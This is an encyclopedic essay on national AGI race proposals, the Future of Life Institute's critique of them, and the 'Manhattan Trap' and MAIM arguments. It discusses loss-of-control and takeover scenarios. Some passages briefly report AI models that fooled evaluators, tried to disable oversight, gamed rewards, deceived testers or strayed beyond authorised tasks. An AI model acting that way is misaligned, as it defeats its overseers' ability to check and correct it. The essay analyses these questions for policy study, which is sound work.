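# The Future of Life Institute and the "Manhattan Trap" critique of national AGI projects

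## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project and the case for racing

A national AGI project is a programme that a state funds or directs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI) before its rivals. AGI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and ASI means AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all of them. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put such a project at the top of its annual list of recommendations. It modelled the proposal on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, and named China as the rival. Critics answered that such a race would harm the country that ran it, even if that country won.

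Much of the criticism came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Tegmark rejected the commission's proposal soon after it appeared. The critique takes its name from "The Manhattan Trap", a paper by Corin Katzke, who researches AI governance, and Gideon Futerman, who studies global catastrophic risks.

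### What the commission asked for

Congress created the commission in October 2000. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was opening trade with China and wanted someone to monitor the results. The commission holds hearings, publishes a long annual report and recommends laws. It cannot give out money or legislate, though Kuiken pointed to bills that began as its ideas. For the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), it heard 59 expert witnesses and made 32 recommendations. All 12 commissioners, who include both Republican and Democratic appointees, voted to approve the text.

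The first recommendation was that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different thresholds. The opening half of the definition is close to the usual meaning of AGI, while a system that beat the best human at everything would be well on the way to ASI. So it is unclear which of the two Congress would have been paying for. (In the web version, the USCC's *Recommendations*, the systems would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, which is presumably a slip.)

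Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, along with funds, for AI, cloud and data centre companies. This authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases at once, which would appeal to a company that has to build a data centre before it can deliver anything. The secretary of defence would also give a "DX rating" to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the higher of two priority grades that the US government can attach to orders under its defence production rules, and a supplier must fill a DX order ahead of all lower-rated and unrated ones. An AGI project with this rating could go to the front of the queue for chips, transformers or cooling equipment.

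The recommendation contained no budget, lead agency, deadline or safety conditions. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's Reuters report from the day of publication, noted the lack of any specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, suggested to Tong that faster permits for data centres might be one way to start.

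The commission's reasons were mostly about moving first. In the chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC argued that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. It also judged that the United States was ahead in AI models and total computing power, and that the United States and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. The proposal was therefore a plan to protect a lead. This makes the Manhattan Project a somewhat odd comparison, because its founders feared that Germany was already ahead. Helberg told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". On the day the proposal came out, The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI and geopolitics, called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare".

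### The racing argument

The commission gave only a sketch of the case for racing. Other writers had made it more fully that year, and its best version combines what several of them wrote:

1. AI companies are on course to build AGI within years, and a large state could bring the date forward with money, electricity and chips.
2. AI would not stay at the human level for long. Systems that can do AI research could work in millions of copies, and they would soon produce ASI.
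3. ASI would give the state that held it a decisive military advantage, meaning superiority so great that even a nuclear-armed rival could no longer deter that state. Since progress would be very fast by then, a lead of a year or two might be enough.
4. A rival may well pursue ASI whatever the United States does, and the United States cannot count on finding out in time.
5. A treaty would not remove the danger, because a party that broke it might win outright before the others could catch up.
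6. An authoritarian state with this power would be a far worse outcome than a democratic one with it.
7. A state with a comfortable lead can slow down near the end and spend the time on making its systems safe. A state that is running level with a rival cannot.

Supporters of racing conclude that the United States must build ASI first and that its government should make sure it does. The point about safety distinguishes this from an ordinary argument for an arms race, because it gives people who fear AI a reason to want one side well ahead. But the argument also depends on whoever builds ASI being able to control it, a premise its supporters tend to leave unstated.

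Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out most of these steps in his essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024). By AGI he meant models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, a narrower threshold than the one above, and he thought them plausible by 2027. He expected these automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence to speed up weapons development in a similar way.

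Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap would mean in war. The American-led coalition was perhaps two or three decades ahead of Iraq in military technology. He gives the death toll as 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He reasoned that if ASI packs decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could make a war just as lopsided. He thought this could hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and better interceptors might stop most of the rest.

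The Gulf War supports the claim about conventional forces reasonably well, but it is much weaker evidence for the nuclear claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can deter an attacker without being able to win a war, as long as some of its warheads would survive and reach their targets. An attacker would have to be confident that almost none would. The racing argument depends heavily on the forecast that ASI could provide this confidence, and that forecast involves several technologies at once.

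Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the problem of controlling AI at OpenAI, took the danger of losing control seriously, and his answer was for the United States to build a large lead. A two-year lead would let it spend some months at the critical point on alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, whereas with a two-month lead any pause would risk defeat. He had little hope for a treaty between equals, since either side could break out of it quickly, but he thought a country with a clear lead could offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for restraint. He also doubted that private companies could keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and he expected the US government to take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028.

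Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a related position in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can carry out long tasks on its own. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own chip supply, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, in the hope that more and more countries would join until even its worst adversaries preferred accepting the bargain to competing.

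Amodei argued for racing without a Manhattan Project. He did not ask the government to build the AI, and his plan relies on allies and export controls, whereas the commission's relies on federal contracts. His plan also has a stated end point other than permanent domination. It works only if a nuclear-armed adversary waits while the coalition pulls ahead, and it is hard to predict whether one would.

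Amodei has since changed his advice about speed. In September 2026 he published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down, and paused the training of its most capable models. Slowing down does not necessarily contradict the coalition plan, in which the purpose of a lead is partly to leave room for a slowdown, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice to scale quickly.

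The commissioners defended their proposal in an interview with Axios in February 2025. Kuiken, who had brought the idea to his colleagues, said AGI was where everyone was heading and that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". He imagined the project as a set of contracts with AI companies and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through industry. Shortly before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American observers with the quality of its models. Kuiken said he had told the other commissioners to assume they might at any time be surprised by how advanced China was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. This is an argument for acting without evidence of a Chinese AGI project, because the evidence could come too late. The argument has some force, but it would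 also justify racing against a rival that was not racing.

Axios asked how the commission had weighed the concern that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability, and that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them. His preference for the US government matters if AGI can be controlled, but Axios had asked about losing control of it, and in that case it makes little difference which government had it. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation. He said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

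### What became of the proposal

The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) makes ten key recommendations, and none of the nine public ones repeats the call for an AGI project. The public recommendations on AI concern chips. The commission wanted tracking technology in advanced chips, and a rule that would let Chinese customers rent the use of the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. The remaining key recommendation, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it calls for an AGI project.

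The commission later applied the same reasoning to quantum computing. It asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with significant funding for quantum computing. It presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its most advanced work, and it warned that a first-mover advantage "could yield irreversible strategic consequences".

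Schriver and Kuiken had become chair and vice chair by the time the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. It includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report, describes defensive AI recommendations. Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before use in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Exporters of advanced AI chips would have to certify that sales to China did not crowd out American needs. The summary mentions no AGI project, though USCC staff were still using the commission's 2024 definition of AGI in the March 2026 working paper *Two Loops* (2026).

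There is no public sign that Congress has funded the programme. Its closest step was the defence authorisation act of December 2025, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study and plan for advanced AI, including AGI. Congress remains enthusiastic about the race itself. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, found support from both parties for keeping the American lead at a hearing in June 2026. Congress has also been slow to restrain AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September, and the accord on model safety that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September was voluntary.

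The federal programme that most resembles the proposal is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and said the United States was in a race for dominance in AI. The resemblance is mostly in this language. Trump directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, train AI models for science on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them.

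The Genesis Mission thus aims to use AI to produce scientific results, whereas the commission's goal was AGI itself. A model that could only find better reactor materials would be a success for the Department of Energy but irrelevant to the commission's goal. The two efforts could overlap, since agents that automate physics research may also be useful for AI research. But the order sets no AGI target and gives AI suppliers no DX rating. The work also depends on funding from Congress, because a president cannot appropriate money.

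## Tegmark and Aguirre on why no nation would win

The racing argument assumes that whoever builds ASI will be able to control it. Tegmark denied this in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an October essay against Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. ("Hopium" is slang for false hope, here the hope that AGI will obey its builder.) When the USCC made its recommendation a month later, he made the same argument against it in a short statement, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). Aguirre then developed it into a full case against building AGI under present conditions.

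### The suicide race

A country that wins an ordinary arms race comes out ahead of its rival. Tegmark thinks an AGI race is different and calls it a "suicide race", in which both sides suffer a disaster if either reaches the finish line. His argument needs three premises:

1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or how to give it acceptable goals.
2. Racing makes this more likely, because an American push would draw China in and both countries would cut corners on safety.
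3. An AGI that nobody controls harms the country that built it as much as the rival.

Tegmark based the first premise mostly on his reading of the research. His group at MIT had worked on AI safety since 2017, and he considered it highly unlikely that a solution would come in time if companies kept scaling quickly. He argued that most work on aligning language models trains them not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

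Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system. One commenter pointed to several published sketches, and another wrote out his own plan. Tegmark replied to the second commenter that the plan contained no proofs or even numerical limits on risk. This is a much higher standard than having a plan, though Tegmark would say that regulators already apply it to aircraft.

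The third premise depends on what happens after AGI is built. Like the supporters of racing, Tegmark expected AGI to improve itself quickly into something far more intelligent than people. He added that it might come to control nuclear and financial systems, in which case the US government would lose power to it just as the Chinese government would.

Whether winning the race is better than having no race depends on how likely the winner is to keep control. Suppose the winner keeps control with probability p, gains W if it does and loses L if it does not. Winning is better only if pW is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must exceed L/(W + L). If losing control is ten times as bad as victory is good, the winner needs about a 91% chance of keeping control. Tegmark puts p very low and L at more or less everything, so for him winning is worse than having no race. Supporters of racing who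 agree about L must think either that p is very high or that the rival will race whatever they do, which would rule out having no race.

### Tool AI under national standards

Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the scientific AI that had just earned its developers a Nobel Prize. Each country would allow any AI tool that met its safety standards, with stricter rules for more dangerous tools, as countries already do with drugs and aircraft.

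Tegmark would require AGI developers to give a numerical guarantee of safety. His benchmarks are jet engines, with a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, with a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. No company can give such a guarantee for AGI, so none could sell it. He would apply the rule to development as well as to sales, as with research that could start a pandemic.

Tegmark expects countries to regulate AI to protect their own people, as they do with drugs, without needing a treaty first. Once the United States and China had each done so, they would have an incentive to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

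The comparison with drugs fails when only some countries impose a ban. A country that bans an unsafe drug protects its citizens even if its neighbours sell it, but by Tegmark's own account, a ban on uncontrollable AGI protects nobody if another country builds one. National standards are therefore enough only if every state capable of building AGI independently concludes that the race is suicidal. Anthropic was less optimistic when it raised the idea of a pause in June 2026. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, it concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several leading labs "in multiple countries".

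Readers of *The Hopium Wars* also objected to Tegmark's definition of "tool AI". Most people think of a tool as something that does nothing on its own, but his definition would include a fully independent agent as long as its developer could guarantee control. One commenter thought the term was just a new name for what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI. Tegmark had said earlier in the same exchange that companies, not regulators, would have to show that their products met the standards. That would be a significant change in policy, but it doesn't settle which systems could pass.

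### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is more specific about which systems to build and which to avoid. He wrote in a personal capacity, though he described his views as compatible with the institute's. He defines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. This adds autonomy to the usual definition. A Go program is highly capable and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. Aguirre would keep building systems like these, along with general assistants that leave the important decisions to people, but would close the "gates" to full AGI and ASI.

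Aguirre sees four ways for a race to end: the racers stop, by agreement or by force; one of them wins and stops the others; they destroy one another's capacity to continue; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He doubts that anyone can simply win. The first to get AGI must also prevent everyone else from getting it, and nuclear-armed rivals that saw this coming would try to steal or destroy the system. If the race continues, its speed leaves no room for the careful work that control requires.

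AI could also gain power without disobeying. A commander whose enemy plans with AI has to let his own AI decide more, or fall behind. Because the AI's advice is good, he keeps taking it, and eventually his job is to click "yes, go ahead". This part of the argument depends only on competition, so it would hold even if the technical problem turned out to be easier than Tegmark expects.

Aguirre thought an American Manhattan Project would do little to speed up AGI, since companies were already spending tens of times what the original had cost. He expected it mainly to prompt China to copy it and to make agreements harder. He instead proposed an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, covering security features in chips, mathematical proof that an off switch works, secure software, and AI for science. The work on AI for science would be close to the Genesis Mission. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the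 institute's work on AI and national security, saw that mission as a possible precedent for useful AI tools, according to the institute's newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025).

Aguirre's rules start with computing power, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation, and speed is measured in FLOP/s. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP/s would limit how powerful a model can become and how fast it can operate. A cluster running at the speed cap would take about 116 days to reach the cap on total computation.

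The total includes the computation used for any larger model that supplied training data, so a company could not avoid the cap by training a small model on a larger one's answers. In March 2025 no existing system exceeded the cap. Aguirre conceded that better algorithms might require lower caps or make computation largely irrelevant as a measure.

Liability could take effect sooner. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would be liable for harm even if no one proved fault. Everyone responsible for the system would share this liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Regulators would later add the tiers below. In these tiers, a "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

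| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, and a permanent kill switch |
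| 4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in the top tier would last until an international agreement raised the cap. Aguirre wanted the United States to begin with a pause of its own, which it could lift if other countries refused to follow. He therefore relied more on international agreement than Tegmark did.

### Why superintelligence would absorb power

In *Control Inversion*, an essay published in November 2025, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would take power from their makers. The essay proposes no policies and concentrates on this claim, the one that matters most to a state in an AI race. Aguirre defines control of an AI system as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

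He gives three reasons why people could not do this with superintelligence. Control is adversarial, so people would be competing with something faster and better at strategy. Even a system with good goals would think too quickly and deeply for anyone to direct it. Companies that are racing also have strong incentives to delegate decisions and neglect controls.

Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While this executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff get through 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. Even loyal staff might start working around the boss, because waiting for each decision would stop the business.

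A state racing to build AGI wants power over its rival, and for that it must control the system. A benevolent ASI that acted on its own judgment might produce a good outcome for everyone, but it would not be a weapon the state could use. Aguirre concludes that winning the race would only determine who releases an uncontrollable power into the world.

Aguirre's mathematical support is weaker. In *Keep the Future Human* he cited Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from control theory that a controller needs roughly as many settings as the system has ways to vary. But someone who only wants to be able to cut the power does not have to match everything an ASI might do. Cutting the power becomes hard if the ASI tries to prevent it, so the argument depends largely on whether the ASI would resist. Aguirre acknowledged that the formal results were less thorough than ordinary mathematics, and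 he left open the possibility of a provably safe design.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the comparison with the slow executive "quite persuasive". In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) wrote that the arguments were "getting harder to rebut" because problems that Aguirre and others had predicted were appearing in AI systems already in use. One is reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success.

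### How likely is loss of control?

One objection to Tegmark's argument is that a developer could build an AGI without releasing it. The developer could keep the system on isolated computers, test it and switch it off if it failed. Winning the race would then lead to disaster only if the winner were careless.

OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

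This episode supports both sides. The tests caught the problem, and OpenAI gave up a release date in a competitive market, which counts against the premise that racers always cut corners. But one of the world's leading AI companies had trained a model that it could not trust to follow instructions. Tests are useful only while the model cannot fool the testers, and Aguirre points to evaluations in which models did so and tried to disable oversight. A state that thought its rival was months behind would also be tempted to believe a good test result.

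Others accept the danger but fear something else more. Noosphere89, a commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, thought the real crux was whether loss of control was worse or more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. Another commenter expressed the disagreement as a formula:

P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism | people keep control) × P(people keep control)

The two camps may agree on how likely tyranny is if people keep control of AGI, and differ only on how likely people are to keep control. Suppose that half of the futures in which people keep control end in lasting tyranny. If the chance of keeping control is 90%, the probability of tyranny is 45% and that of losing control is 10%. If the chance is only 10%, tyranny falls to 5% and loss of control rises to 90%. Tegmark replied that even someone who feared tyranny far more should not build AGI without a convincing plan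 for controlling it, and neither should China. He said both countries could build controllable tools and go on deterring each other as they do now. This is a good answer if China agrees, but if it doesn't, someone who thinks the chance of keeping control is 90% has a coherent reason to race.

Tegmark's statement on the USCC was less careful. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, and said its proposal defied a scientific consensus. But the commission had not addressed whether AGI could be controlled, an omission that was negligent but hardly fraudulent. His main evidence of consensus was a 2023 warning, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that AGI could cause human extinction. People can sign that warning and still expect humans to keep control of AGI, as Amodei evidently does.

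Researchers disagree about the reasons to expect a catastrophe as well as the odds of one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which takes the danger seriously, calls the premises behind power-seeking AI "plausible but not certain". The essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* disputes Tegmark's third premise. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI would probably not subjugate or eradicate people. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that humans are still around three years after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. That is a poor argument, because the institute mainly fears systems more powerful than any that existed in those years.

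In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious user, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The same month Anthropic wrote that AI able to build its own successors "might increase the risks of humans losing control", according to 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*. Some researchers suspected a business motive, since the company had just filed to sell shares to the public. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who said the big companies were joining a "hype train". The warnings show that serious people consider loss of control possible, which is a weaker claim than the near-certainty in Tegmark's statement. But a state would need far less than near-certainty to reject a crash programme with no safety conditions.

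### Can tool AI still be told apart from AGI?

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to. In 2025 he judged GPT-4 general but not autonomous, and OpenAI's later o3 model strong in intelligence. By these criteria, the leading agents of 2026 are probably strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence and belong in tier 3, even if they fall short of the best people at many things.

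The line therefore still exists, but the leading products seem to have crossed it. In March 2025, Aguirre's rules would mostly have stopped companies from building something new. Now they would require governments to restrict systems that people already use, or to demand safety cases that nobody knows how to write. Tegmark's test would have much the same effect, because no developer can offer the numerical guarantee he wants for a leading agent. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* raised this problem in 2024 by asking where an early reasoning model such as o1-preview would fit and whether the West should abandon that whole type of technology.

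Even a perfectly obedient tool, such as an agent that automates AI research, may help to build AGI. When a commenter raised this, Tegmark said that standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. Aguirre's 2026 essay series, "A Better Path for AI", takes a similar approach. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he argued for purpose-built tools with limits on access and guardrails outside the system. Now that the most capable models are also agents, restricting what a system is permitted to do is more practical than restricting its capability, but an operator in a hurry can change those permissions.

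### The institute's campaign

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute took the argument to the public with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower threshold than the usual one for ASI. It does not mention AGI, so it calls for less than Aguirre's essay did.

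The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 120,000 signatures after just over a month.

An accompanying poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. In Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as opposing a race, but a person can dislike unregulated development and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

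In March 2026 the institute helped unite conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups behind a declaration of 34 principles, the first set of which was about keeping humans in charge, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026), issued when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause that June, Aguirre warned of "a runaway to superintelligence" but said the companies' growing recognition of the problem should give everyone hope. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

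In July the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its bleak forecasts, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 rather than banning it. Its researchers thought people could delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The institute became more specific in September. After world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the superintelligence race, it welcomed their appeals but asked for practical solutions. Four days later, its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement by heads of state by demanding pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, according to the institute's *Media room*.

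## The Manhattan Trap and its three dangers

Tegmark and Aguirre's case depends on how likely people are to lose control of AGI, which supporters of racing can dispute. In *The Manhattan Trap*, dated December 2024 and published the following month, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to avoid that dispute. They accept the premises of the racing argument and try to show that those premises do not support its conclusion.

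Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions without defending them. The first is that ASI would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. The second is that states are rational, understand what ASI would mean and care above all about their own survival, a view that political scientists call defensive realism. The argument for racing needs both, because coming second would be tolerable if ASI gave no such advantage, and a state that didn't know about the advantage would have no reason to race for it. Someone who rejects these assumptions therefore has little reason to accept the critique, but has also given up the usual reason for racing.

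On these assumptions, a state would have to avoid three dangers in turn: a war before it finished the project, loss of control over the AI once the project succeeded, and tyranny at home even if it kept control of the AI. If these risks were independent and the state had an 80% chance of avoiding each, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

### Why the argument concerns ASI

Katzke and Futerman focus on ASI because it offers the clearest route to a decisive advantage. AGI might strengthen a country mainly as its businesses and armed forces adopted it, but adoption would take time, and rivals could adopt it too. Several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might bring much the same economic benefits. The advantage would be decisive only if military capability increased very quickly and the new capability could defeat nuclear deterrence.

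The critique therefore applies in full only to a project whose purpose is decisive power over a rival, which is a narrower target than the USCC's wording. The commission asked for AGI, although part of its definition described something closer to ASI. Most of the argument would not apply to a programme that used AGI to raise productivity, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to ASI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a more recent study by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports the distinction. Stokes argued that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to find uses for it that were worth the cost.

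### War before the project is finished

A rival that expected an American ASI to defeat its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories. It would have to act before the ASI existed, since it would expect nothing to deter the United States afterwards. It might choose cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is modest evidence, because players who attack may see the same logic a real government would, but they do not risk their own cities.

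The leading state faces a dilemma over secrecy. If foreign spies can steal its research or its model weights (the learned parameters of a trained model), its rivals can keep pace and the lead disappears. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Security tight enough to prevent theft, however, leaves rivals with no easy way to catch up and more reason to attack. It may also put off researchers the project needs, and it tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which are easier to attack.

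The dilemma is incomplete, because a country that steals a model also needs chips to run it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models. Theft would then narrow the American lead without closing it, and China would know how far behind it was. That could be more dangerous than either a leaky project or a secure one.

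Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a state could race without much risk of war, and reject them all:

- **Rivals do not understand what ASI would mean.** In that case they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The United States hides its progress.** A project of this size would give itself away through its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
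- **Rivals think they might win.** They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would have to be very close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

The point about unaware rivals is too hasty, because a government might race if it expects its rival to become aware later, which is close to Kuiken's reasoning about DeepSeek. But the rival would have to stay unaware while the United States spent enormous sums on the project, and publicly recommending the project to Congress makes that less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) found it far from clear that China was racing to ASI and warned that American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

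### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from similar premises and also rejects a Manhattan Project, but argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

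They call their system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of ASI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

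Both papers thus advise the leading state to hold back. Katzke and Futerman count sabotage among the risks of racing and look to a treaty to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage immediately, and in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe it as a path towards verifiable agreements between states.

Several critics had complained that MAIM lacked red lines. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja proposed drawing one at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They expected a recursion to take months or years to produce ASI, which would give rivals time to disrupt it. They also argued that a bid for dominance through ASI could count as an act of war, so that sabotage would be self-defence.

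This line would be hard to see from outside, or even from inside. Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of AI speeding up its own development were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A company could go from mostly to fully automated research without any event that a foreign government could point to.

Researchers at the think tank RAND raised a different problem. A state loses its ASI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat of sabotage would still force the state to spend heavily on defences and steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable answer, but slowing a determined state achieves less than deterring it.

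A RAND researcher also questioned whether states could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is easier than he suggests, because the chip supply chain is fragile, security at most AI companies is lax and the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground.

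### Would a nuclear power attack?

The objections to MAIM also apply to Katzke and Futerman's fear of war, since a country is unlikely to carry out a threat that isn't credible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach ASI in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. An attacker would also risk nuclear retaliation, since the first Trump administration declared in 2018 that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

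Delaney later estimated a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had ASI. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would attack in a way that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works.

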